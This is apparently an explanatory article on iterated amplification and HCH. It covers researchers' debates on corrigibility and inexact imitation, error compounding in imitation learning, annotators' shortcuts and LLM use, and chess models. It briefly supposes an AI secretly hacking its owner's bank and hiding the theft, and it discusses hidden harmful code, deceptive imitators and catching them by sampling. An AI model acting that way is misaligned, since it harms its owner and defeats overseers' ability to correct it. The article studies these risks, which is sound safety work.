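Saunders also described an intermediate arrangement for when the table would be too large to write down. A safety team writes a manual on how to split questions corrigibly, and a hired worker studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. This "overseer's manual" makes safety depend more on the team's preparation than on the worker's good intentions, though he might still ignore the manual when nobody is checking. The team also takes the engineer's place, because its members decide what counts as helping and may have their own reasons for the choice.

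Wei Dai replied that using the manual loses one attraction of Christiano's approach. People had hoped that an AI could learn from humans how to reason, so that researchers would not have to find and solve every problem in advance. Saunders agreed to some extent, but noted that a person with a manual can still recognise a misspelt question that a table could not handle.

### Knowledge that gets lost in the pieces

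A good translator can turn a French sentence into an English one without being able to explain how. That skill can't be used if the sentence is split up so that nobody sees all of it. Christiano accepted this loss. He wrote that after enough splitting, the system may know no French and be left with advice such as consulting a dictionary. He called the person in this position an "impoverished overseer".

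Wei Dai argued that being helpful is a skill of the same kind. To help Rosa, a person has to imagine what she is like, work out what she meant, and balance her request against her other interests, mostly without knowing how they do it. If they see only small pieces of the work, they become literal-minded and may not notice that a request is ambiguous. In Wei Dai's example, he asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know that this is against his morals.

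Christiano replied that the hacking would be a failure of competence. It would be incorrigible if the AI hid the theft because it knew its owner would correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of getting his feedback. He thought a competent system would easily avoid the bank example. For other cases, he hoped to find a small core of reasoning that never works against its user and gets better at understanding people as more copies work together. It could also draw on outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai thought consulting people would bring back the original dilemma, because asking them large questions may corrupt them and asking only small ones won't give the system all it needs.

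They also tried the method on a sentence that Wei Dai had chosen for its subtle ambiguity, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano would divide the sentence in two at every possible point, have copies list plausible meanings for each half, and have other copies judge the combinations. This gave him one of the two readings, but he said a tree would have to go much deeper to find the other, perhaps by searching a very large database.

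Christiano called Wei Dai's argument "a reasonable but not decisive objection". His distinction between motive and competence holds for the bank, because an AI that misunderstands its owner is not pursuing another aim. But a node also needs judgement to recognise that a step would mislead Rosa or take a decision away from her, and splitting the task may remove some of that judgement. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after working through the low-bandwidth version. He warned people who find the high-bandwidth version plausible against treating Christiano's confidence as support for it, because Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was more likely to work.

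### Whether instructions can rule out dangerous searches

Evan Hubinger defended imitative amplification, his name for training a model to imitate a human who consults that same model. Perfect imitation would produce HCH, a tree of "just a bunch of humans", and researchers can reason about people and how they work together. If engineers instead trained the model to win a human's approval, the tree would also contain models, each optimized to give the answers that those below it in the tree would approve of most. Nobody knows what a model that maximized approval would say.

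Hubinger attached the condition that the humans follow instructions not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs, since a program can optimize for a goal that no human in the tree has. Saunders added that they must not search all possible texts for the one that would win the most approval. He argued that without such rules, imitative amplification belongs in the same class as training for approval. He expected that writing rules that still allow a very capable system could take substantial further research, as with the overseer's manual. He would use imitation wherever it can solve a problem without a search, but he feared that many problems need one.

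Hubinger assumes that people follow their instructions, but Hugh may be tempted to break them, as he might be with Udell's rulebook. A perfect imitation of Hugh would have all the same temptations, though a trained assistant might not.

One commenter doubted that a low-bandwidth tree could do complex work without running arbitrary programs. Hubinger agreed that it probably couldn't do very much, and favoured the high-bandwidth kind. He thought banning such programs might make HCH less capable, but treated this as separate from whether HCH is trying to do what people want. A commenter answered that anyone could then make HCH safe by telling the humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so the claim means little unless it specifies how capable the system has to be. Hubinger called this a good point and restated his view that real people with careful instructions would be more likely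 to produce an HCH that is too weak to compete than one with the wrong aims.

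## Inexact copies: errors in a tree of imitators

Engineers can't feasibly build a perfect imitation of Hugh, and researchers disagree about whether a slightly inexact copy would be safe. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted its safety in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which also includes Christiano's replies.

### How exact a copy has to be

Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a person has the same alignment properties as the person. He said he would trust some people, including Christiano, with enormous power and expect them to hand it back later. Exact copies of such people would avoid the usual problems of training an AI to win approval.

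One of these is what Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose engineers train an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily test whether the program solves them, but not whether it does anything else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact copy of Hugh would hide such code in the program only if Hugh would.

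With an inexact copy, the protection depends on how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky would feel fairly secure with a copy that was exactly like Christiano except for an IQ five points lower. He would not feel secure if the engineers knew only that the copy's outputs were numerically close to Christiano's, because a clever adversary can do harm with small changes. If they knew only that people can't tell the copy from a human, they would have no protection against anything people can't detect.

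He also argued that it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shuusaku than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would probably be smarter than anyone alive, and the engineers would have to trust it to imitate honestly before they had a safe system to help them check. A weaker imitator would be less dangerous in itself, but it would also copy the person less exactly.

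Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He hoped to deal with hidden side effects in two other ways. In "informed oversight", a smarter overseer looks for harmful consequences and can partly see how the model reached its decision. The engineers would also search for situations in which the model is likely to behave badly, or for good evidence that it won't. He considered both problems hard, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either turned out to be impossible.

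Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what kind of inexactness matters. He expected imperfect imitators to "mess up all over the place", but he wanted to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". An inexact Hugh who gets the price of a clutch wrong is less useful, but he becomes dangerous if something in the system is optimising for another aim, such as getting Hugh to buy from a particular dealer. Christiano therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

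A commenter objected that people who work for others have conflicting interests even without AI. Christiano replied that he had described a goal, not something he had achieved, and that evolution has given human workers plenty of reasons to serve themselves. He listed several pressures he was still struggling with, including ideas that spread because they are good at spreading, and harmful scheming that sometimes arises in the human's behaviour. Better imitation would copy this scheming more accurately rather than remove it.

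Yudkowsky wanted evidence that goodness survives repeated copying. He used D for the permitted degree of imperfection. A D-imitation is an imperfect copy of a person, and a DD-imitation is an imperfect copy of a team of D-imitations. Iterated amplification needs both kinds of imitation because it distils one team after another.

They also disagreed about how much checking would be needed. Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors and comparing them with the real human wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, in which a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only a billion, or one in a million. Random checks would rarely find a corrupted message. He estimated that catching such predictors would take 14 million samples, each a day of one person's thinking, or about 38,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed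 number of samples for each bad predictor would be enough, though he had become pessimistic about using many predictors at all.

### Copying Bob

The dispute resumed in November 2021 in the comments on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. Edouard Harris restated the plan there with an imaginary man, Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. In his example, engineers train a model on Bob's actions and run it a million times faster, so in one year it can do a million years of Bob's thinking about how to make AI safe.

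Harris first took Yudkowsky's objection to be that nobody could find a trustworthy enough Bob. Yudkowsky corrected him, writing that the "imitated Bobs are imperfect" and would kill people if they did vast amounts of work. In his view, a copy of Bob good enough to consult itself repeatedly would arrive many years too late.

Harris tried again to restate Yudkowsky's view. He said the biggest risk was inexact copying rather than an untrustworthy Bob, even if the copying errors were random and nobody was trying to exploit them. He added that anyone able to make those errors small enough would already have built an AI with general human-level abilities, and somebody else would have built one earlier by an easier method. Yudkowsky accepted this restatement only as closer to his view ("Closer, yeah"). He said that a sufficiently complicated arrangement would break even a faithfully simulated Bob,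 but he expected HCH to fail long before that.

Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky that a model trained by plain imitation may behave like Bob in training but have a different aim. He wanted a model whose only aim is to make its next output match what Bob would write with the help of many copies. Such a model might have to reason about distant consequences to predict Bob, but it would not aim to bring them about.

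Another commenter, dxu, arguing as Yudkowsky might, doubted that an imitator could lose Bob's capacity for deception but keep his ability to plan, since both come from reasoning about how to reach a goal. Hubinger replied that the engineers should imitate something that would not deceive anyone. Bob's trustworthiness therefore matters again, however good the copying is.

### A tree with 1,111 nodes

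How much a small copying error matters depends partly on how many copies there are and whether they fail together. Suppose each node in a tree asks ten sub-questions, and there are three levels below the top. The number of nodes is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111.

If each node deviates with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance that at least one deviates is

1 − 0.999¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.67.

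So a model that is 99.9% faithful on each question will probably deviate somewhere in the tree.

Most of these deviations happen at the bottom, where 1,000 of the nodes are, and the nodes above may ignore them. Suppose a node passes on a bad reply from below with probability q. On average, the number of deviations that reach the final answer is then

0.001 × (1 + 10q + 100q² + 1,000q³).

This comes to 1.1 if the nodes pass on every bad reply, 0.16 if they pass on half, and 0.004 if they pass on one in ten. With ten branches, each added level makes less difference than the last only if a node stops more than nine in ten bad replies.

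Voting helps much more when the errors are independent. If three copies answer each question, using the same replies from the nodes below, and the majority decides, a node fails only if at least two copies deviate. The probability of that is about three in a million. The chance of a failure anywhere in the tree then drops from 67% to about 0.3%.

But voting does nothing against a trigger that all the copies share, such as one of Udell's adversarial questions. Having the same values lets copies work together in exact HCH, but they can't correct a fault they all have. If each question has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a phrase that makes every copy deviate, the chance of at least one failure stays at 67%. Even if only a tenth of the deviations are shared and the rest are independent, the chance is still about 11% after voting.

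Voting can amplify a deviation. If three copies each independently skip a receipt 60% of the time, the majority skips it about 65% of the time.

When the conditions are right, voting works at a very large scale. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, it takes just over a million moves. The system makes a separate request for each move and keeps asking until one answer leads by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the correct answer wins with probability

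1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also threw out badly formatted replies because they took bad formatting as a sign that the reasoning might contain an error too, possibly one that other replies shared.

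Their method requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The Towers of Hanoi also has a known division into steps and a correct move at each step. Hugh's question about his car has neither. If most copies of an imitator have learned to give a lazy answer, voting will select it.

Language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to the same questions. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, so the errors of better imitators may not be more independent.

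In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. Some agreement is unavoidable when a question offers only a few options, and none of these mistakes requires a motive. The copies in a tree of imitators would be less varied than these models because they would all come from the same training.

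### One mistake leads to another

So far, each node has had a fixed chance of deviating. But when an imitator takes many actions in a row, one mistake can make the next more likely. Suppose a model that processes expense claims opens the wrong folder. The worker it imitates never opened that folder, so the log contains no example of what he would do next. The model guesses, and a bad guess may take it further from anything in the log.

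Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case the cost of this grows with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps and ε the model's error rate in situations that the human reached. If every step can cost at most 1, the model's total cost exceeds the human's by no more than

T²ε.

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 10.

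The square appears because a longer task gives the model more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong after it. Suppose the model gets every step wrong after its first mistake. About 90.5% of runs are perfect, and the other 9.5% contain about 51 wrong steps each. The average over all runs is 4.9 wrong steps, roughly half the bound. A person who watched a few runs would probably see no mistakes.

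Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect in language models. They gave the models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their context included their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not by itself reduce the effect, but letting them reason before answering did.

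Another remedy is to have the human supply the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their method DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation". The model attempts the task, and the human records what he would have done in each situation the model reached. The engineers add these records to the old ones, train a new model on all of them, and repeat. If the resulting model has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most

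uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the human can correct the mistake at once, u may be 1, and the bound for 100 steps is 0.1. If nobody can recover from the mistake, u may be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again.

In iterated amplification, too, H works with the current model's replies, so H′ can learn how H reacts to its mistakes. But the human's behaviour is still the standard. If the worker skips one receipt in ten when he adds the new records, a model that also skips one in ten has made no error by this measure. DAgger can stop the model from adding mistakes of its own, but the model will still copy the human's mistakes.

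Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation, with no further help from the human, can also avoid the quadratic cost. Their result requires four conditions:

1. The engineers train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the action the human took.
2. The models that training can choose from include one that behaves exactly like the human.
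3. The model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
4. The human is deterministic, so that he always does the same thing in the same situation.

Under these conditions, the number of recorded runs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the length of the task, not with its square. If the total penalty for a run has a fixed limit, the number of runs needed doesn't grow with length.

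The proof uses the chance that the model and the human differ somewhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because both meet the same situations until they first differ. If it is 0.001 for a run of 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.1. If the model has an error rate of 0.001 at each step, the chance of a difference somewhere in the run can be nearly 10%, and the extra cost can again be almost 10. The result of Foster and colleagues is therefore consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. It shows that under the right conditions, the error over a whole run falls with more records just as quickly for long tasks as for short ones.

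| Training | What the 0.001 measures | Most extra cost in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The human's own runs only | Errors per step, in situations the human reached | 10 |
| DAgger, when the human can recover at once (u = 1) | Errors per step, in situations the model reached | 0.1 |
| DAgger, when recovery takes ten steps (u = 10) | The same | 1 |
| DAgger, when nobody can recover (u = 100) | The same | 10 |
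| Logarithmic loss, under the four conditions | Chance of any difference in a whole run | 0.1 |

Human workers often fail the fourth condition. Someone who skips one receipt in ten, with no pattern visible in the log, does not always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that for such people, the number of runs needed can still grow with the square of the length, even with queries to the human during training. It grows only in proportion to the length if no single action makes much difference to the final result.

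Outside language, compounding can be worse. A robot's joint movements vary continuously, so it can never match the human's movements exactly. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proved that errors can then double with each step. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding appears milder when the model chooses from a fixed set of actions, as a language model does when it picks the next word.

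A tree's accuracy also depends on whether training covered the questions its nodes will face. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) studied models that learn single steps and must then combine them. Its bound multiplies the single-step error rate by a "coverage factor", which depends on how much more often each situation comes up in the combined task than in training. If every kind of question is as common among the tree's 1,111 nodes as it was in training, the factor is 1,111, and with an error rate of 0.001 the bound allows 1.1 deviations, as in the earlier calculation. If one kind of question is ten times as common in the tree as it was in training, the bound rises to 11. The bound doesn't apply to questions with no recorded answer, because it covers only situations that occur in training.

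### When no available model matches the person

The second of Foster and colleagues' conditions is also doubtful for human workers. A model of limited size, trained on records that leave out most of what the worker saw and thought, may not be able to behave exactly like him. Researchers call this misspecification. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that ordinary imitation got much worse as tasks became longer, and that DAgger declined less. In an earlier experiment, where the model could match the expert, length made little difference. Based on this comparison, the paper suggests that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of records.

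Even the best available model will differ somewhat from the human, and training may not find that model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that ordinary next-word training can choose a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Any training method that adds up a separate penalty for each word has the same weakness. Another method keeps the factor constant, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

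*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an efficient method for a simple class of models that choose between two symbols. The method's error amplification factor grows only with the square root of the length, so for 100 steps it is around 10 instead of 100, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that no efficient method that has to pick a model from this class can do better in general. The proof assumes that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved efficiently, even by randomized methods.

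Their smallest example shows how ordinary training goes wrong. In each run, a person makes 100 choices, each 0 or 1. In 99 runs out of 100, he chooses as if tossing a fair coin. In the remaining run, which the model can recognise from the start, he chooses 1 every time. The model has one adjustable number between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 reproduces the ordinary runs perfectly and gets only the rare one wrong.

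Training with the logarithmic loss sets it to 1 instead, because the loss heavily penalizes assigning low probability to all 100 choices in the rare run. The model then chooses 1 about 52.5% of the time in ordinary runs and 73% of the time in the rare one. If each 1 is a skipped receipt, the model skips fewer receipts than the worker on his one bad day and more on the other 99. More records would not help, since Jiang and colleagues calculated the result for unlimited data.

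## Paid annotators: the motives behind the training records

People who produce training records for a living have reasons to cut corners similar to those of the invented worker who writes "receipt checked" without opening the receipt. Annotators, as the industry calls these people, label data, write prompts and example answers, and grade a model's replies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, linked Amazon to 18 suppliers of this work, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Some suppliers employ or contract their workers, while others are platforms that offer tasks to a large pool of people online. Nieman Lab found journalists with more than ten years' experience doing hourly work of this kind on one platform, Outlier.

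### What the job rewards

On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which researchers have long used, clients post small tasks at a fixed price. A client can reject finished work without paying or giving a reason, and still keep the work. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 437 comments in which MTurk workers discussed rejection. A worker whose work is rejected loses the pay and the time spent. Rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which clients use to decide who may do their better-paid tasks.

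The workers said they protect themselves by preferring short tasks with clear requirements, because they lose less if the work is rejected. One used a character counter and deliberately wrote 50 characters more than the minimum. McInnis and colleagues concluded that some workers think less about quality and more about earning the most for the least effort. A minimum length rewards padding, and workers tell one another how to pass attention checks, which are questions clients add only to test whether a worker is reading.

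Workers often have to guess what a client will accept. *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) examined tasks from 135 MTurk clients and found that 77% did not explain what would lead to acceptance or rejection, although workers generally found the instructions easy to follow. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) found incomplete instructions in 12 of the 56 language tasks available for inspection. Workers had reported their earnings for 54 tasks, and 24 of these paid less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

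Hourly pay gives workers less reason to rush, unless the employer also sets a target time. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, US data workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those with a target time felt it was often too short for them to do the task accurately.

### Handing the task to a language model

By 2023, workers could also use ChatGPT as a shortcut. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) offered MTurk workers one dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They expected this to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. A worker who pasted the abstract into ChatGPT and finished in one minute would earn at a rate of $60 an hour.

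The researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on 320 that ChatGPT had written. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier assigned 21 (46%) a probability above 50% of coming from a language model, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything. The classifier labelled all five as human. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model.

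Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and estimated that about a third used a language model. They then tested ways to prevent this on another 720 workers. The estimate fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when they directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy the text. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made almost no difference. Of the 31 workers identified by the strictest test, only 11 admitted using a language model.

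The summaries that seemed to come from a language model were more alike than the others, but they kept more of the abstract's important terms (40.1% against 31.2%), which the researchers used as a measure of quality. Engineers who selected the best summaries for training by this measure would therefore tend to select the ones a language model had written, and a model trained on them would partly imitate ChatGPT.

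### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of AI use in crowd work range from 1% to more than 80%, depending on the platform, the task and what the researchers counted. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven surveys and found significantly more AI-generated answers in the surveys from after 2022.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who said they had used a language model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

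Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on MTurk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of this group used a language model anyway. The workers still wanted to finish quickly, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over time. About 68% of them had used it for at least one submission, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The share made with any AI could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services.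 For Prolific as a whole, the share could also be lower, because the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

This low figure is compatible with the estimate of about a third for summaries, since a worker may use ChatGPT for a tedious summary but answer opinion surveys without help. For an imitator, the share of AI-assisted work in its own training records matters more than the platform average, and one heavy user can greatly raise that share in a small dataset.

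Pay did little to discourage the practice. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the ChatGPT history showed that the study had prohibited AI, and the workers were paid every time.

Researchers who notice that workers have used language models do not always remove the resulting answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language-model use, and six of them had kept such answers in their data without any special treatment.

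Annotators who evaluate AI systems have also used language models to do their work. In a pilot for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the researchers caught an annotator using one to compare AI-written research plans. They then added instructions to the guidelines in white text, which a person would not see but a language model would read if an annotator pasted in the whole document.

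### Habits and instructions in the data

Even annotators who work honestly leave personal habits in the records. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets written by online workers. In one, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to answer the questions. Adding the writer's identity to each question raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also learn to recognise the most productive writer's questions from the text alone.

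They then tested BERT on questions by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than in a test with randomly chosen questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in only about half the tests. These writers might have written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues moved some of a writer's questions into the training data and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the writer's habits. It hardly changed on the largest dataset, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

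Some habits come from the client. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared the examples in the instructions for 14 datasets with what workers wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions asked "What is the name" of something. In five of the datasets, workers used the most common pattern more often than the instructions did. The pattern was much less common when clients gave no examples, which the researchers checked for two datasets.

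Because all the workers read the same examples, they tend to pick up the same habits. Training that averages over workers may cancel individual quirks, but it will keep the habits they share. The "overseer's manual" that Saunders proposed for hired workers could have a similar effect, and the people writing it might not notice which examples the workers were copying.

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Parmar and colleagues already found that size helped. They trained models only on questions that followed the pattern in the instructions, then tested them on questions that did not. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the same model, the smaller model scored about 16% lower on average than it did on questions that followed the pattern, and the larger one about 8% lower. Later researchers also tried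 to use the differences between workers. For example, *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) aims to improve models by giving them a representation of each annotator.

### Three reasons for the same answer

Suppose an annotator has to choose the more helpful of two replies to someone who wants to lose weight quickly. Reply A explains a strict fast in detail, and reply B briefly recommends seeing a doctor. The instructions say that a helpful reply is one that answers the question fully, but he chooses B. He may have had any of these reasons:

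- **Low effort:** he read only the shorter reply.
- **A misread instruction:** he thought "helpful" meant good for the person's health.
- **A considered disagreement:** he understood the instruction but thinks the fast is dangerous and does not want to reward it.

The recorded choice is "B" in each case. A misreading is strictly a mistake, since the annotator is trying to do the task, but it looks the same in the data as a deviation. If the next pair had a short, reckless reply and a long, cautious one, the lazy annotator would pick the short reply and the one who disagreed would pick the long one. A model trained only on the first choice has no data showing which of them to imitate.

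The people who used ChatGPT for their summaries may also have had different reasons. Many probably wanted to save time. Others may not have realised that the client wanted unaided work, and Sehgal and colleagues usually could not tell whether a study allowed AI. Some may have thought ChatGPT's summary was better, and the important terms it kept give that view some support.

Whether a considered disagreement is a deviation depends on what the client wants from annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers use annotators' rankings of a model's replies to change how the model behaves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for these judgements: extension, evidence and authority. Choosing B is a deviation if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, but objecting is part of the job if they have authority over how the model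 should behave.

Clients can learn more by changing the task. The table gives the results one would expect, though none of these tests is conclusive.

| Test | Low effort | Misread instruction | Considered disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question later, with the replies in a different order | The choice often changes | The choice usually stays the same | The choice usually stays the same |
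| Ask for a reason | The reason is vague or does not fit the replies | The reason shows the misunderstanding | The reason states the objection |
| Explain the instruction again | Little changes | The choice changes | The choice usually stays the same |
| Pay a bonus for accuracy | The work improves | Little changes unless he rereads the instruction | He may hide his objection |

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled how two sentences were related, for example whether the second contradicted the first, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still approved their own explanation. This method separates slips from differences that people stand by. It would not catch someone who misunderstood the instructions in both rounds, and it could also miss a worker who gets both labels and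 explanations from a language model.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) varied both the rules and the pay. Its 307 annotators labelled images for £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. Those with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7%. If clearer rules alone reduce errors, the workers had probably misunderstood the task. If a bonus alone reduces them, the workers probably hadn't been trying hard enough. But a bonus for matching the client's answer also pays people to hide their disagreement, which makes the records look more accurate without changing anyone's mind.

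Ordinary quality control is less informative about workers' motives. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how a company should monitor annotators and how many samples of their work it must inspect to assess them reliably. Inspection can show that a worker often gives unexpected answers, but the company would still have to find out why.

### From annotators to H

The organisers of HCH would choose H for his judgement, brief him carefully and give him enough time. For one of Anthropic's early datasets, however, researchers hired MTurk workers with the platform's "master" qualification and picked the most prolific, without filtering them by agreement or other direct measures of quality (*Decoding Alignment*, 2025). Selecting for output may favour workers who use the quickest shortcuts.

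A hand-picked H would probably make fewer low-effort deviations, and he could ask about instructions he did not understand, but he might disagree with the task more often. An annotator usually knows little about the project, and one label among thousands is unlikely to change anything important. Hugh may believe that a great deal depends on his answer, which is one condition under which he might abandon the question for something he considers more valuable.

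A model trained on annotators' records could therefore learn to pad its answers or guess what a client will accept, and its training data might contain few examples of anyone refusing a task for the good of the world. Hugh's own records might contain none if he only answered questions about clutches while being recorded.

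## Chess models trained on weak players

Researchers can seldom tell from annotators' records whether an imitator has weakened or strengthened a habit, because nobody knows for certain which answers were careless. This is easier to check in chess, where Lichess, a free site, publishes its users' games and Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can evaluate each move.

Chess errors are failures of skill. A player who leaves his queen undefended still wants to win, so chess can't show what a model does with a worker's aims. But it can show how training on many people's choices changes how often each choice appears. The same arithmetic applies when a worker skips a receipt, because the records contain only choices.

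### Stronger than their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to continue the written records of Lichess games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The researchers gave the models neither the rules of chess nor any indication of which moves were good. They measured each model's strength by having it play 300 games against three weakened levels of Stockfish.

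The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms the best of the people it learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not achieve this.

The proposed explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. If the blunders in a position are spread over many moves, a good move can still be the most common one. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, choosing the likeliest move instead of sampling from the learned probabilities raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points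 in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%.

In the paper's mathematical setting, sampling from the learned odds can't produce transcendence, even with perfect training. A perfect imitator that samples this way plays as if a randomly chosen player from the pool made each move. Its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position.

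Zhang and colleagues suspected that the third model failed because the players it learned from made less varied choices. They wrote that a 1000-rated player may resemble "a noisy 1500 rated player", but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They counted the moves people chose in common positions and found less variety as the rating cap rose. This fits the explanation, but they had only three models to compare and could measure variety only in positions that recur often, mostly near the start and end of a game.

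### Sampling temperature

The setting that moves a model between sampling from its learned odds and always choosing the likeliest option is called the temperature, T. An option to which the model gives probability p gets the weight

p^(1/T),

and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the new probabilities.

Suppose 60% of workers answer a question properly, and the rest deviate in four different ways, with 10% choosing each. At T = 1 the weights equal the original probabilities, so the model copies the mix. At T = 0.5 each probability is squared. The proper answer gets a weight of 0.36 and each deviation gets 0.01, so the proper answer's new probability is

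0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.90.

| Temperature | The 60% option | Each 10% option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 15.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

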